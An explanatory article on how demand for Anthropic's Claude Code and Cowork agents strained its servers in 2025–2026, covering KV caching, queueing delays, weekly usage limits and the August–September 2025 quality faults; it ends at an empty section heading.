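# Demand for Claude Code and Cowork and the strain on Anthropic's servers, 2025–2026

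## The January 2026 report and the two products

Claude is a family of large language models, programs that read and write text, made by the American company Anthropic. Claude Code and Cowork are Anthropic products in which the model carries out tasks on a user's own computer instead of only replying to questions. Programmers use Claude Code to write and repair software. Cowork offers the same abilities for office work, such as sorting files or drafting a report. The model runs in data centres, so greater use of either product adds to the load on Anthropic's servers. During 2025 and 2026 Anthropic limited its subscribers' usage, had repeated outages and bought large amounts of new computing capacity. Demand for the two products explains part of this history, though outages can also have technical causes.

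In January 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz opened an issue of his weekly newsletter, *AI #151: While Claude Coworks*, by writing that "Claude Code and Cowork are growing so much that it is overwhelming Anthropic's servers." He added that the two products had for weeks supplied a large share of the AI news worth reporting, so he would cover them in separate posts. The issue dates from between 15 and 18 January, since it describes a change that xAI made to its chatbot on 15 January and tells readers to hurry with a fellowship application due on the 18th.

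Mowshowitz's remark about the servers is a summary line. He gave no figure, named no outage and quoted nobody at Anthropic, and the issue has no section on the servers because he was moving the subject elsewhere. The nearest thing to evidence is a CNBC profile he cited, which reported that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in each of three years and that its business customers had increased from under 1,000 to more than 300,000 in two years. These figures indicate very fast growth, but they don't measure the use of the two products or the state of the servers. Mowshowitz was writing as an outsider who regularly used Claude Code, so he would notice quickly when the service failed but could not see why.

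His point about the news is easier to confirm. In the previous issue, *AI #150*, he had already deferred a new version of Claude Code to a separate post. Those posts became a series, which by *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* also covered Codex, OpenAI's rival product. One account from those weeks, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog on 4 January, came from someone working on software at Google. This person said they had described a problem to Claude Code and received, within an hour, what a team there had built over the previous year, but added that the result was an imperfect toy version based on existing ideas.

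### Claude Code and Cowork

A language model on its own can only produce text. An agent is a model run in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding the next step until the task is done. Claude Code is an agent that works in the terminal, the window where programmers type commands. Anthropic explains in *How Claude Code works* that the agent can read and change a project's files, consult the record of earlier changes and run any command the programmer could run. Programmers can interrupt it at any point and choose which actions need their approval.

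Anthropic illustrates the loop, in its documentation for developers, with a small repair. A programmer asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in a file that handles logins. (Tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should.) The work takes four turns, a turn being one pass through the loop:

1. Claude Code runs the tests and gets back a report of three failures.
2. It reads two files, the login code and the tests for it.
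3. It edits the login code and runs the tests again. All three pass.
4. It writes a short message saying that it has fixed the fault, and the loop ends.

The commands run on the programmer's machine, but the model runs on Anthropic's servers. At every turn, Claude Code sends the model all the text for that step, called the context, which includes the original request, the files and the results of earlier commands. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference, and it requires compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. A company's serving capacity is the amount of inference it can carry out at one moment with the compute it has assigned to inference. In the example, the programmer typed one sentence and Anthropic's servers had to answer four times. Larger jobs can involve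 a sequence of dozens of tool calls.

Anthropic developed Cowork after discovering that people were using Claude Code for much besides programming. VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files* reports that the company built it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. Anthropic released it on 12 January 2026 as a research preview, an early version meant for learning how people use it. Only subscribers to Max, the company's more expensive personal plan, could try it, and only on macOS, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026). Anthropic extended access to the cheaper Pro plan on 16 January, to companies on the Team and Enterprise plans on 23 January and to Windows on 10 February, according to the dated updates in its *Cowork* (2026).

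A user of Cowork picks a folder, describes a task in ordinary language and lets the agent do it. Willison tried it on a folder of unfinished articles on the day of its release, as he describes in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026). He asked it to look at drafts from the past three months, check which he had already published on his website and suggest the ones closest to being ready. Cowork ran a command that found 46 text files changed in the past 90 days. It then looked at their contents and made 44 web searches, restricted to his site, to see which had been published. It named three drafts as nearly finished and gave a reason for each. Willison thought this was a good answer, although one of the three was a set of instructions that he had already published elsewhere and never intended for his blog.

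The two products are technically similar. Willison judged Cowork to be Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and a ready-made sandbox, which keeps the agent away from files the user has not shared. Anthropic also says it built Cowork on the same foundations as Claude Code. According to Jalloh's *What Happened to Cowork in Claude, and Why* (2026), Cowork reached the web and mobile phones on 7 July 2026, and Anthropic folded it into the ordinary chat window of its desktop application on 16 September.

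When Mowshowitz wrote the January report, Cowork was between three and six days old, and for most of that time only Max subscribers with a Mac could open it. Cowork may have added to the load that week, but the growth that had been in the news for weeks must have been in Claude Code. Mowshowitz wrote in the same issue that a good deal could change once Cowork got "into a better state".

### Subscriptions and the API

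Customers pay for Claude by subscription or through the API. Subscribers pay a flat monthly price, which in January 2026 was $20 for Pro and $100 or $200 for Max, and can use Claude up to a usage limit, a cap on use within a five-hour window or a week. The API lets other software send requests to the model, and its customers pay for each token the model reads or writes.

A programmer can use Claude Code by signing in with a subscription or by supplying an API key, a code that charges each request to an account. The model does the same work either way. Anthropic warns in a May 2026 version of its *Error reference* for Claude Code that a key left in the computer's settings takes precedence over a subscription, so people with a working subscription may use a different account from the one they expected. In January, Cowork was available only with a subscription, so all its early use fell under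 a flat price.

API customers pay by the token, so Anthropic's income rises with its costs. But a subscriber who runs Claude Code all afternoon pays no more than one who asks it a single question, and Anthropic covers the cost of the extra computing until the subscriber reaches the usage limit.

In January, Willison (2026) relayed an estimate from Simon P. Couch, a self-described heavy user, that his own use of Claude Code came to $15 to $20 a day at API prices. Over 22 working days, that makes $330 to $440 a month, compared with $100 or $200 for a Max plan. The gap may overstate what such a customer costs Anthropic, because API prices may include a profit. A flat price can also be profitable if enough subscribers use little. However, Anthropic did not design Cowork for light use, and its announcement encouraged people to queue up several tasks and let Claude work on them in parallel.

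A usage limit caps this cost, and the company can also charge customers for usage beyond the limit. By autumn 2026, subscribers on paid plans could turn on "usage credits" to continue past the limit at pay-as-you-go rates.

### What users mean by "overloaded"

People who complain that Claude is overloaded may be describing an outage, a usage limit they have reached, or answers that have become slow or poor. These problems have different causes, which only sometimes include a shortage of serving capacity.

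*Troubleshoot Claude error messages* uses "outage" only for technical faults that make Claude unavailable or much worse for all or most users. Anthropic announces outages on a public status page, in incident reports that record the fault, its times and sometimes its cause. "Capacity constraints" are times when the system is working normally but demand is so high that Claude cannot respond to some messages. The two look much alike to users, but Claude Code shows an error number that helps tell them apart. A 500 means that something inside the service has failed unexpectedly, while a 529 means that the service is temporarily at capacity for everyone. Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model, so a user who gets a 529 from Opus, one of its stronger models, may be able to continue with Sonnet.

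A usage limit affects one account and doesn't mean that anything has broken. The message shows which limit was reached and when it resets, and other customers can go on working. Limits are indirectly connected with capacity, and in *Claude API errors* Anthropic gives managing capacity as one reason for restricting API customers' usage. But a subscriber can hit a limit when the servers have plenty of room, and a 529 error does not count against a subscriber's allowance.

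Anthropic's own messages have sometimes blurred the line between customer limits and server capacity. In the May 2026 version of Claude Code, customers who exceeded an API key's rate limit saw error 429 with a note that this might be "a temporary capacity issue". Users also confuse the two. When the user anujbans posted a 529 error in *Claude API Error*, a discussion thread from spring 2026, the first person to reply dismissed the downtime and complained that a single question on a free account had used up the whole five-hour allowance.

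Slow answers can be a sign of mild overload. Claude Code retries a failed request up to ten times, waiting longer between attempts, before it shows a 529 error, so the user may notice a brief shortage only as a delay. A very large response or a bad network connection can also cause a long wait.

Poor answers are harder to trace because they come with no error message. In the *Error reference*, Anthropic attributes most of them to the state of the conversation: a nearly full context, outdated instructions, a low reasoning setting, or a smaller model that the user selected earlier and forgot about. Anthropic also states that Claude Code does not silently change model versions, though it can switch to a fallback model in specific cases, such as when a user has used up their Opus allowance. This assurance comes from the company itself and covers only the model version. A server fault or a change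 to the software around the model could still make answers worse.

Mowshowitz did not specify what he had seen. Taken literally, his sentence describes capacity constraints, meaning that working servers receive more requests than they can answer. This is hard to check, because Anthropic states in the troubleshooting article that capacity issues will not appear on its status page, although the *Error reference* directs anyone who gets a 529 to that same page to look for "capacity notices". Both texts date from later in 2026, so they may not reflect what Anthropic posted in January. Claude may have turned requests away on days without an incident report, and some incident reports may record software faults unrelated to demand.

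## Why agents use so much serving capacity

Each of the four requests that Claude Code sent while repairing the login file contained more text than the one before. How much capacity such a session uses depends on how the servers handle long texts and how much of their earlier work they can reuse. Anthropic doesn't publish the details of its servers, but most large language models run in broadly the same way. In 2026, several research groups measured what happens when agents use them.

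### How a server answers one request

The server first processes the whole context, in a stage engineers call prefill. In every layer of the model, the chip computes a key and a value for each token, both of which are lists of numbers. The model compares later tokens with the keys to find which earlier parts of the text matter to them, then takes information from the matching values. Because the whole input is available from the start, the chip can work on thousands of tokens at once. The speed of prefill depends mainly on how fast the chip can do arithmetic.

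In the next stage, decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the keys and values of the whole context. This moves a lot of data but takes little arithmetic, so a chip serving only one user would leave most of its computing power idle.

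Servers therefore group many users' requests into a batch. The chip fetches the weights once and uses them to write the next token of every answer in the batch. But each user has a different context, so the chip needs room for every user's keys and values, which together make up the key-value cache. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) explains that this memory limits how much a server can gain from batching.

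Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, estimated how much memory a context needs. The models they studied at Microsoft are confidential, so they used the published design of Llama-2-70B, an older open model. It has 80 layers, each with eight keys and eight values per token, and each of these consists of 128 numbers of two bytes:

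2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

At this rate, a chat of 2,000 tokens takes about 0.7 gigabytes and a coding session of 100,000 tokens takes about 33 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, has 640 gigabytes in total. The model's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, and the remaining 500 would hold about 760 of the chats or 15 of the coding sessions. Anthropic's models have a different design, so their numbers will differ, but the ratio of about fifty to one holds for any model that stores a fixed amount per token.

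Long contexts also slow down the other requests in the batch. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this using a request with a 10,000-token context. Each new token took 8.0 milliseconds when the server handled that request alone, 11.1 milliseconds when the batch also contained a request with 128,000 tokens, and 14.4 milliseconds when it contained two of them.

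The mix of requests determines whether a server runs out of computing power or memory first. If many users send long texts that the server hasn't seen before, computing power runs out first. If users have long contexts and add only a little at each step, memory usually fills up first, and the chip has spare computing power but no room for another user. Agents are mostly in the second group, provided the server can keep what it has already processed.

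### How the context adds up

Suppose that a session has n steps, each of them one request to the model. The first step sends c tokens. Every later step sends all the text of the previous one plus d new tokens, which are the model's last answer and the result of the command it ran. Step k therefore sends c + (k − 1)d tokens, and over the whole session the model receives

n·c + d·n(n − 1)/2

tokens of input. With 50 steps, a start of 20,000 tokens and 2,000 more at each step, the first term is 1 million and the second 2.45 million. That makes 3.45 million tokens, although the session contains only 118,000 tokens of different text: the first 20,000 and 49 additions of 2,000. A server that kept nothing between steps would process each token about 29 times on average.

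The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so long sessions use a disproportionate amount of serving capacity. In the example, the first 25 steps account for 1.1 million tokens and the next 25 for 2.35 million.

It is realistic for a session to start with 20,000 tokens. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, found that Claude Code's own instructions and tool descriptions took up 19,500 tokens before he had typed anything. Extra tools can add far more. In *Claude Codes #3*, Mowshowitz quoted an Anthropic employee, Thariq, on users whose added tools filled over 67,000 tokens. Carrying 67,000 tokens through 50 steps would add 3.35 million tokens of input, nearly as much as the whole example session. In January 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that if tool descriptions would fill more than a tenth of the context, it looks them up as needed instead.

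The context can't grow past the model's limit, which was 200,000 tokens for Opus 4.5, the model Couch mostly used. The example session would reach that limit at step 91. Before then, an agent normally asks the model to replace the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Chang and colleagues counted 3,170 compactions in 35,037 sessions from one day's use of a coding agent. Nearly all of them shortened the context by more than 70%. But compaction is itself a heavy request, on average reading 176,000 tokens, writing 5,000 and taking 156 seconds.

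Cutting text from the context can also raise costs instead of lowering them. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps trying to recover the missing text.

### Prompt caching and its limits

Prompt caching avoids most of the repeated work. The server keeps the keys and values after answering, and at the next step it processes only the new text. With perfect caching, the servers would process 118,000 tokens in the example instead of 3.45 million.

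Anthropic passes much of this saving on to API customers. According to Couch, Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million tokens of ordinary input in January 2026. Text stored in the cache cost 25% more, and text read back from the cache cost a tenth of the ordinary price. The example session's input would cost $17.25 without caching and about $2.40 with it, including about $1.67 for reading old text back.

The model still has to do work for cached text because it compares every new token with everything stored. Chang and colleagues note that this comparison work grows with the length of the cached context, even when the new text is short.

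The cache helps only if a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, since the keys and values of each token depend on all the tokens before it. A program can add text at the end and still use the cache, but if it changes something near the beginning, such as an instruction or a tool description, the server has to process everything after that point again. Compaction loses most of the cache for the same reason, because the new summary replaces the old conversation.

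Most misses come after a pause. Servers delete the stored context after a set time to make room for other users, and in the system Chang and colleagues studied this time was five minutes. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, examined the logs of 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex. When a step followed the result of a command, 97.5% of its input came from the cache. When it followed a message from the user, the share was 84.4%. Commands usually finish within seconds, but people stop to read the answer or go to lunch. *TokTier* (2026) breaks down the same logs by the length of the pause:

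| Pause before the step | Average share of input read from cache |
|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 96% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 93% |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 70% |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 58% |
| Over an hour | 17% |

A request can also miss the cache because it reaches the wrong server. Arya and colleagues studied Deep Research, a Microsoft agent that answers a question through a long series of model calls and searches of company data. When consecutive calls went to the same group of servers, 89% of the context came from the cache on average. When the same model answered from a different group in the same region, the average fell to 29%. Only 2% of calls moved this way, and other differences between the calls may explain part of the gap. Still, the result shows that a company can't send each request to whichever server is free without losing some of the benefit of the cache.

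Caching saves arithmetic but uses more memory, even while the agent is waiting. In Deep Research, the model was working for only 5.6% of the time its sessions' keys and values would have to stay in memory. Arya and colleagues estimated that keeping every session from its first call to its last would take 501.8 terabytes at the peak for 11,358 sessions, equal to the entire memory of about 6,300 H100 chips. Deleting contexts after an idle hour would reduce this to 140.8 terabytes and raise the share of calls that had to process their context again only from 4.07% to 4.53%. These sizes again assume the design of Llama-2-70B.

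Zhu and colleagues calculated the same trade-off for coding. Keeping contexts for an hour instead of a minute would raise the highest possible cache share from 85.4% to 98.6%. But the waiting sessions would then need about five times as much memory as the active ones, up from three quarters as much. A server can move waiting contexts to cheaper memory or to disks, but it has to fetch them back before the model can continue.

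When memory runs short, the server deletes contexts that it will soon need and then has to process them again. This extra work delays other requests, so a shortage of memory also becomes a shortage of computing power. Arya and colleagues simulated a severe case in which servers had a tenth of the memory that the busiest hour required. When the servers always deleted the context that had gone unused the longest, they had to process the context again for 63% of the Deep Research calls. The CacheWise system, which uses an agent's current command to predict how soon the agent will send its next request, cut such deletions by a factor of 2 to 2.6 in tests and shortened whole sessions by a factor of up to 3.5. The same chips can therefore serve quite different numbers of users, depending on how well the company manages the memory.

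### Why service fails suddenly near full use

A service can absorb growing demand for a long time and then become very slow after a small further increase. The standard model of a simple queue explains this. Let S be the average time a request takes on an idle server and u the utilisation, the share of time for which the server is busy. An arriving request has to wait for the requests already there, L on average, before the server deals with it. Its total time T is therefore S + L·S. The average number of requests present equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by T, and the arrival rate multiplied by S is the utilisation. So L·S equals u·T, and

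T = S / (1 − u)

At 50% utilisation, a request takes twice as long as on an idle server. At 80% it takes 5 times as long, at 90% 10 times and at 95% 20 times. If a server can handle 100 requests a minute, going from 80 to 95 adds 19% more requests but makes the average request take four times as long. This happens because requests arrive in irregular bunches, and a server that is almost full can't clear one bunch before the next arrives and has little spare capacity to catch up.

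The model assumes a single server that handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and the times they take follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. Users never give up waiting, and the queue can grow without limit.

Anthropic's service differs from the formula's assumptions on almost every point. It has many chips, and a large pool can run closer to full before delays become noticeable, though they then rise more abruptly. Servers process requests in batches, so a busy server becomes slower for everyone in the batch. The service can also refuse requests with a 529 error instead of letting the queue grow. And an agent waits for an answer before it sends its next request, so when service is slow, new requests arrive more slowly too. The formula shows roughly how delays grow with load, but nobody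 could use it to calculate Anthropic's actual delays.

The delay occurs at every step an agent takes. If a request takes two seconds on an idle server, it takes 10 seconds at 80% utilisation and 40 seconds at 95%. Somebody asking a single question waits that long once, but an agent taking 50 steps needs about 8 minutes at 80% and 33 minutes at 95%, not counting the commands it runs on the user's computer.

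Daily peaks make this worse, because people who use agents for their jobs send most of their requests during working hours. Suppose a service runs at 60% of capacity on average and at 90% in its busiest hour. If demand grows by 10%, the average rises to only 66%, but the busiest hour reaches 99%, and the formula gives a delay of 100 service times instead of 10. The company has to buy enough chips for the busiest hour or shift some use to other times, and in spring 2026 Anthropic set tighter limits for peak hours.

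Automatic retries add requests when the servers are already overloaded. If half of all attempts fail and the software keeps trying, each request takes two attempts on average. Refusing a request before processing it takes the servers little work, but a request that fails halfway wastes the work already done. Claude Code waits longer after each failed attempt, which spreads out the load. But if the wait is too long, the stored context may expire, and the attempt that finally succeeds will need far more work than the first one would have.

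Users can also run several agents at once. With one agent, the person is usually the slowest part of the process. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the agent spent 92% of an average session waiting for its user, or 64% with each pause capped at one hour. Somebody with three agents can instruct one while the other two work. Couch typically ran two or three. In an extreme case, Wilson Lin, an engineer whom Willison interviewed, used thousands of parallel agents to build a web browser called FastRender at Cursor, a maker of programming tools. The number of subscribers is therefore a poor guide to the number of simultaneous requests.

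### What measured workloads look like

Couch took his figures from Claude Code's logs on his computer for the weeks just before the January report. His median session used 592,439 tokens and had 24 requests. He typed 5 of them, and the other 19 returned tool results. He estimated that a typical day's use, worth $15 to $20 at API prices, took as much electricity as 4,400 typical chatbot questions.

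The 4,400 figure compares energy use, not the number of requests Couch sent. It is much less certain than the token counts, and he called the calculation "napkin math". He started from an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and assumed that different kinds of tokens use electricity in proportion to their prices. He also chose the rate for very long contexts, to be pessimistic. The rate for medium contexts would roughly halve the result, to about 2,200 questions, which is still far more than a person could type into a chatbot in a day.

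Zhu and colleagues collected a much larger sample from their own daily work between September 2025 and June 2026. It contains 4,265 sessions with 357,161 steps, in which the models read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million. In the median step with Claude, the model read 126,180 tokens from the cache and 857 other tokens, and wrote 252. At API prices, reading from the cache made up 59.5% of the cost of all the sessions, other input 29.2% and output 11.2%. A few very long sessions account for much of these totals, so the average session cost $9.70 while the median cost $0.61. Zhu and colleagues mostly used agents for research on computer systems, and other users may work differently.

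*The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) lists these sessions alongside those of a consumer chat service. The coding sessions averaged 83.4 steps with 154,000 input tokens per step, while the chats averaged 1.9 steps with 2,300. That works out to about 12.8 million input tokens per coding session and 4,400 per chat, or nearly 3,000 times as many. Caching reduces the gap considerably. The coding agents' servers had to process only about 550,000 tokens anew per session, which is still around 125 times the whole input of a chat.

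The largest sample comes from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed records from June 2026 covering 3.2 million users, 13 million sessions, 761 million model calls and 95 trillion tokens, an average of about 58 calls per session and 125,000 tokens per call. The long contexts in the Washington researchers' logs therefore also occur among a much broader group of users. Liu and colleagues also found that the agents made nearly one tool call per model call, with only occasional messages from the user.

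Caching works well in most of the studies, but not all. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, followed one developer who used Claude Code for 28 days. The developer then used Opencode, a similar open-source agent, for another 28 days with a different model on the company's own servers. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) covers agents working on standard test problems.

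| Study | Workload | Input read from cache |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Claude Code, one developer | 99.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex, 43 developers | 95.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | Opencode on company servers, the same developer | 86.4% |
| *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* | Agents on test problems | 84.6–99.5% |
| Arya and colleagues | Microsoft coding agent, 8,157 sessions | 49.6% |

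The Microsoft figure comes from per-session running totals rather than separate calls, so it is only roughly comparable. The range still suggests that the cache share depends on the software and servers as well as the work.

Servers can waste a good deal of work even when a high share of the input comes from the cache. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, Claude read 95.8% of its input from the cache, but the servers had already processed and lost most of the rest. As a result, they processed 8.1 times as many uncached tokens as they would have with a perfect cache. Chang and colleagues also found that in 59.4% of their 35,037 sessions, the server deleted the context at least once before the agent had finished with it. At the API prices of Claude Opus 4.6, reprocessing the lost text accounted for 31.5% of the total cost.

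The difficulty of a task also does not show in advance how much capacity it will take. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares agentic coding, in which agents repair real software faults from the standard test SWE-bench, with chat about code and short reasoning problems. According to the summary of its results in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), agentic coding used roughly a thousand times as many tokens as the other two kinds of task across eight models, and the same agent could use up to 30 times as many tokens on one attempt at a fault as on another. The attempts that used the most tokens were not the most successful, since agents that get stuck tend to reread files and repeat failed commands.

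## 2025: growth and the first weekly limits

Claude Code began in late 2024 as an experiment by Boris Cherny, an engineer who had joined Anthropic that September and wanted to learn how its API worked. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he recalls building a small program that ran in the terminal so that he wouldn't have to design an interface. When he asked it what music he was listening to, the model found out by writing code that opened his music player. Cherny did not know the programming language it had used, and he would not have thought to answer the question by writing code.

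He worked on the program for a couple of months before releasing it inside the company, where a fifth of the engineers used it on the first day. Anthropic released a public preview on 24 February 2025, the same day as a new model (Willison, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, 2025). The general release followed in May. By November, Claude Code had reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic announced the figure in December, when it bought the maker of Bun, a program that Claude Code runs on.

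Anthropic's total revenue run rate also grew, from $1 billion in January 2025 to $5 billion by August and $7 billion by October, according to company figures collected in Willison's *Anthropic acquires Bun* (2025). By the end of the year it was roughly $9 billion. Claude Code therefore brought in between a ninth and a seventh of Anthropic's revenue in November.

Claude Code's share of the server load may have been quite different from its share of revenue. A run rate of $1 billion is about $83 million a month, which could come from 420,000 subscribers paying $200 or 4.2 million paying $20, and subscribers pay the same flat price however much they use. It is also unclear from the announcement how Anthropic divided the income from subscriptions, which cover ordinary chat as well as Claude Code.

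### The weekly limits

Signs of strain appeared within two months of the general release. In July 2025, The Decoder reported that subscribers on the $200 Max plan were reaching their limits much sooner than before, some after a few requests. Anthropic had not announced any change. When the news site TechCrunch asked about it, the company said only that it was working on slow response times. The main usage limit at the time reset every five hours and varied with server load.

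Later that month, Anthropic emailed subscribers that it would add two weekly limits on 28 August. The user thebestmoshe posted the full email on the forum Hacker News under the title *Claude Code weekly rate limits*. One limit capped all use of Claude over seven days, and the other capped use of Opus 4, then the company's strongest model. The existing five-hour limit did not change.

Anthropic expected the weekly limits to affect fewer than 5% of users. In the email, it wrote that Claude Code had grown at an unprecedented rate, and that some customers were sharing accounts, reselling access or running Claude around the clock. It said these practices were "impacting system capacity for all". Anthropic also acknowledged recent reliability and performance problems, which it was still trying to fix.

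According to the email, most subscribers to the $100 Max plan could expect 140 to 280 hours a week of Sonnet 4, the cheaper model, and 15 to 35 hours of Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so nobody could use 280 hours without running more than one copy of Claude Code at once. The Opus limit was much easier to reach. Over five working days, it came to three to seven hours a day, and Anthropic warned that people who had large projects or ran several agents would run out sooner.

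A weekly limit reduces total use, and so Anthropic's costs, but it does not specifically address a shortage of serving capacity at peak times, because subscribers can still use their whole allowance in the busiest hours. One person in the Hacker News thread suggested that Anthropic let customers schedule jobs for quiet periods instead. Another doubted that there were many quiet periods, because customers were spread across America, Europe and Asia, but also reported seeing the most overload errors during European afternoons.

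Other people in the thread objected that someone who used up a five-hour allowance could come back the same day, but someone who used up a weekly one could go days without a tool they had come to depend on. They also pointed out that 5% is one user in twenty, a larger share than companies usually mention in such announcements. Developers quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* complained that the company was punishing many people for the actions of a few.

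The most common complaint in the thread was that subscribers could not see how much of their allowance they had left. Several commenters thought this would make people use less than they had paid for, for fear of running out, and some believed Anthropic intended this. Others defended the company, arguing that it had a scarce resource to share out and that building a reliable meter is harder than it looks.

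One subscriber's figures suggest that people could use Claude Code heavily without abusing it. The subscriber used Opus for about five hours a day, four days a week, with one copy of Claude Code and nothing running overnight. A tool that reads Claude Code's logs estimated that this use would have cost about $120 a day at API prices, or $1,800 so far that month. The subscription cost $200. Twenty hours a week was also within the range at which people on the $100 plan could expect to reach the Opus limit. The weekly limits were therefore likely to affect some people who were just using Claude Code for their work, as well as those who shared accounts or ran it continuously.

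Anthropic had added a usage meter by autumn, but the complaints continued. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on 1 October that paying customers were hitting the weekly limits within hours. One $200 subscriber, who had never come close to the limit in previous weeks, used up the week's Opus allowance in six hours of work. Six hours is far below the range Anthropic had given for the cheaper plan, though it is unclear from this one account how many agents the subscriber was running or how long their contexts were.

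### Faulty answers in August and September

The weekly limits took effect on 28 August. Complaints about the quality of Claude's answers surged the next day. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), published on 17 September, attributed the problem to three overlapping software and configuration faults rather than to an effort to save compute.

| Fault | Models affected | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
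|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September; last fixes by 18 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters and errors in answers | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 28 August (Opus) or 2 September (Sonnet) | Not given |
| The most likely token dropped out | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to 4 September (Haiku) or 12 September (Opus 3) | Not given |

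The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of Sonnet 4 with a context window of a million tokens. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how engineers spread work across the servers increased the number. The worst hour was on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others because the system tends to keep sending a conversation to the same server, which normally helps with prompt caching. A single misrouted request could therefore spoil a whole session.

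The second fault came from a wrong setting on Anthropic's TPUs, AI chips made by Google. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious mistakes in code.

The third fault affected how Claude chooses its next token. The model gives every possible token a probability, and the software picks at random from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 99%. To find these tokens quickly, the TPUs used an approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results and left out the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the problem. In late August, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. They later switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

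Anthropic found the faults largely because users complained. It normally tests new software with standard sets of questions before releasing it to a small group, but these tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic also restricts its engineers' access to customers' conversations for privacy reasons, which made the problems harder to reproduce. The symptoms varied between models and types of chip, and when complaints surged on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change. The third fault was especially hard to reproduce because the same request could succeed once and fail the next time. The engineers never reproduced it in Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

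In the report, Anthropic denied reducing quality to save compute: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." It had already written in its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), that it never did so intentionally. Outsiders can't inspect the servers to verify this. But the explanation is detailed, includes several embarrassing mistakes and accounts for symptoms such as Thai characters, which cost-cutting would be unlikely to cause. Willison welcomed the detail but said Anthropic's reputation for reliability had "taken a notable hit".

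Anthropic also ran short of server capacity that summer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Todd Underwood, the company's head of reliability, who wrote that before these faults there had been "capacity and reliability problems throughout much of July and August". Extra chips would have helped users who waited on slow servers in July, but not those who got garbled answers on 31 August because of the bugs.

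Demand may still have contributed indirectly to the faults. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google to have enough capacity worldwide, and each kind needs its own software. Two of the three faults occurred only on Google's chips. The approximate method failed only with certain batch sizes, so load may also have affected when that fault appeared.

### The holiday increase and the complaints of January

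Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November, the same month Claude Code reached its $1 billion run rate. According to *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* (2025), Anthropic doubled the five-hour and weekly limits for individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans from 25 to 31 December. It also reset everyone's weekly allowance at the start of that period. Team and Enterprise customers did not get the increase.

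Within days of the holiday increase ending, developers complained that their limits had shrunk. Some reached the maximum within minutes or hours while doing light work, such as reading documentation, according to Techzine's *Claude developers concerned about usage limits*. A few analysed their own logs and concluded that their allowance had fallen by tens of percent. Anthropic denied tightening the limits and said they had returned to normal. It had been able to offer the increase because many business customers were less active over the holidays, which left computing power unused.

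The end of the offer fits the timing and could explain a large drop. A subscriber whose doubled allowance returned to normal would have half as much as in the holiday week, even if Anthropic had changed nothing else. A large drop from early December would suggest a real cut, but Techzine did not report which weeks the developers compared.

The offer can't explain every complaint, however, because some came from business accounts, which Anthropic had left out of the increase. Some users blamed a recent version of Claude Code for using more tokens than necessary, and a few found that going back to an older version helped. Anthropic was investigating but had not found a general error in how the software handled tokens. Such an error was possible, since in spring 2026 Anthropic traced similar complaints to a fault that made requests miss the cache.

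Anthropic's *Claude subscription usage limits not visible in Claude.ai and Claude Code* (2026) records a fault during this time that kept subscribers from checking their usage for about ten hours, from the evening of 7 January to the early morning of 8 January, UTC. This may be one reason developers complained of missing statistics.

The end of the offer is therefore the most likely explanation for most Pro and Max subscribers, and there is no good evidence that Anthropic secretly cut their limits. But subscribers could not firmly rule out a cut, because the July email gave their allowances as ranges of hours rather than numbers of tokens. The top of the Sonnet range was twice the bottom, so Anthropic could have halved some people's allowances and stayed within the published range.

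## The outages of January 2026 and their causes

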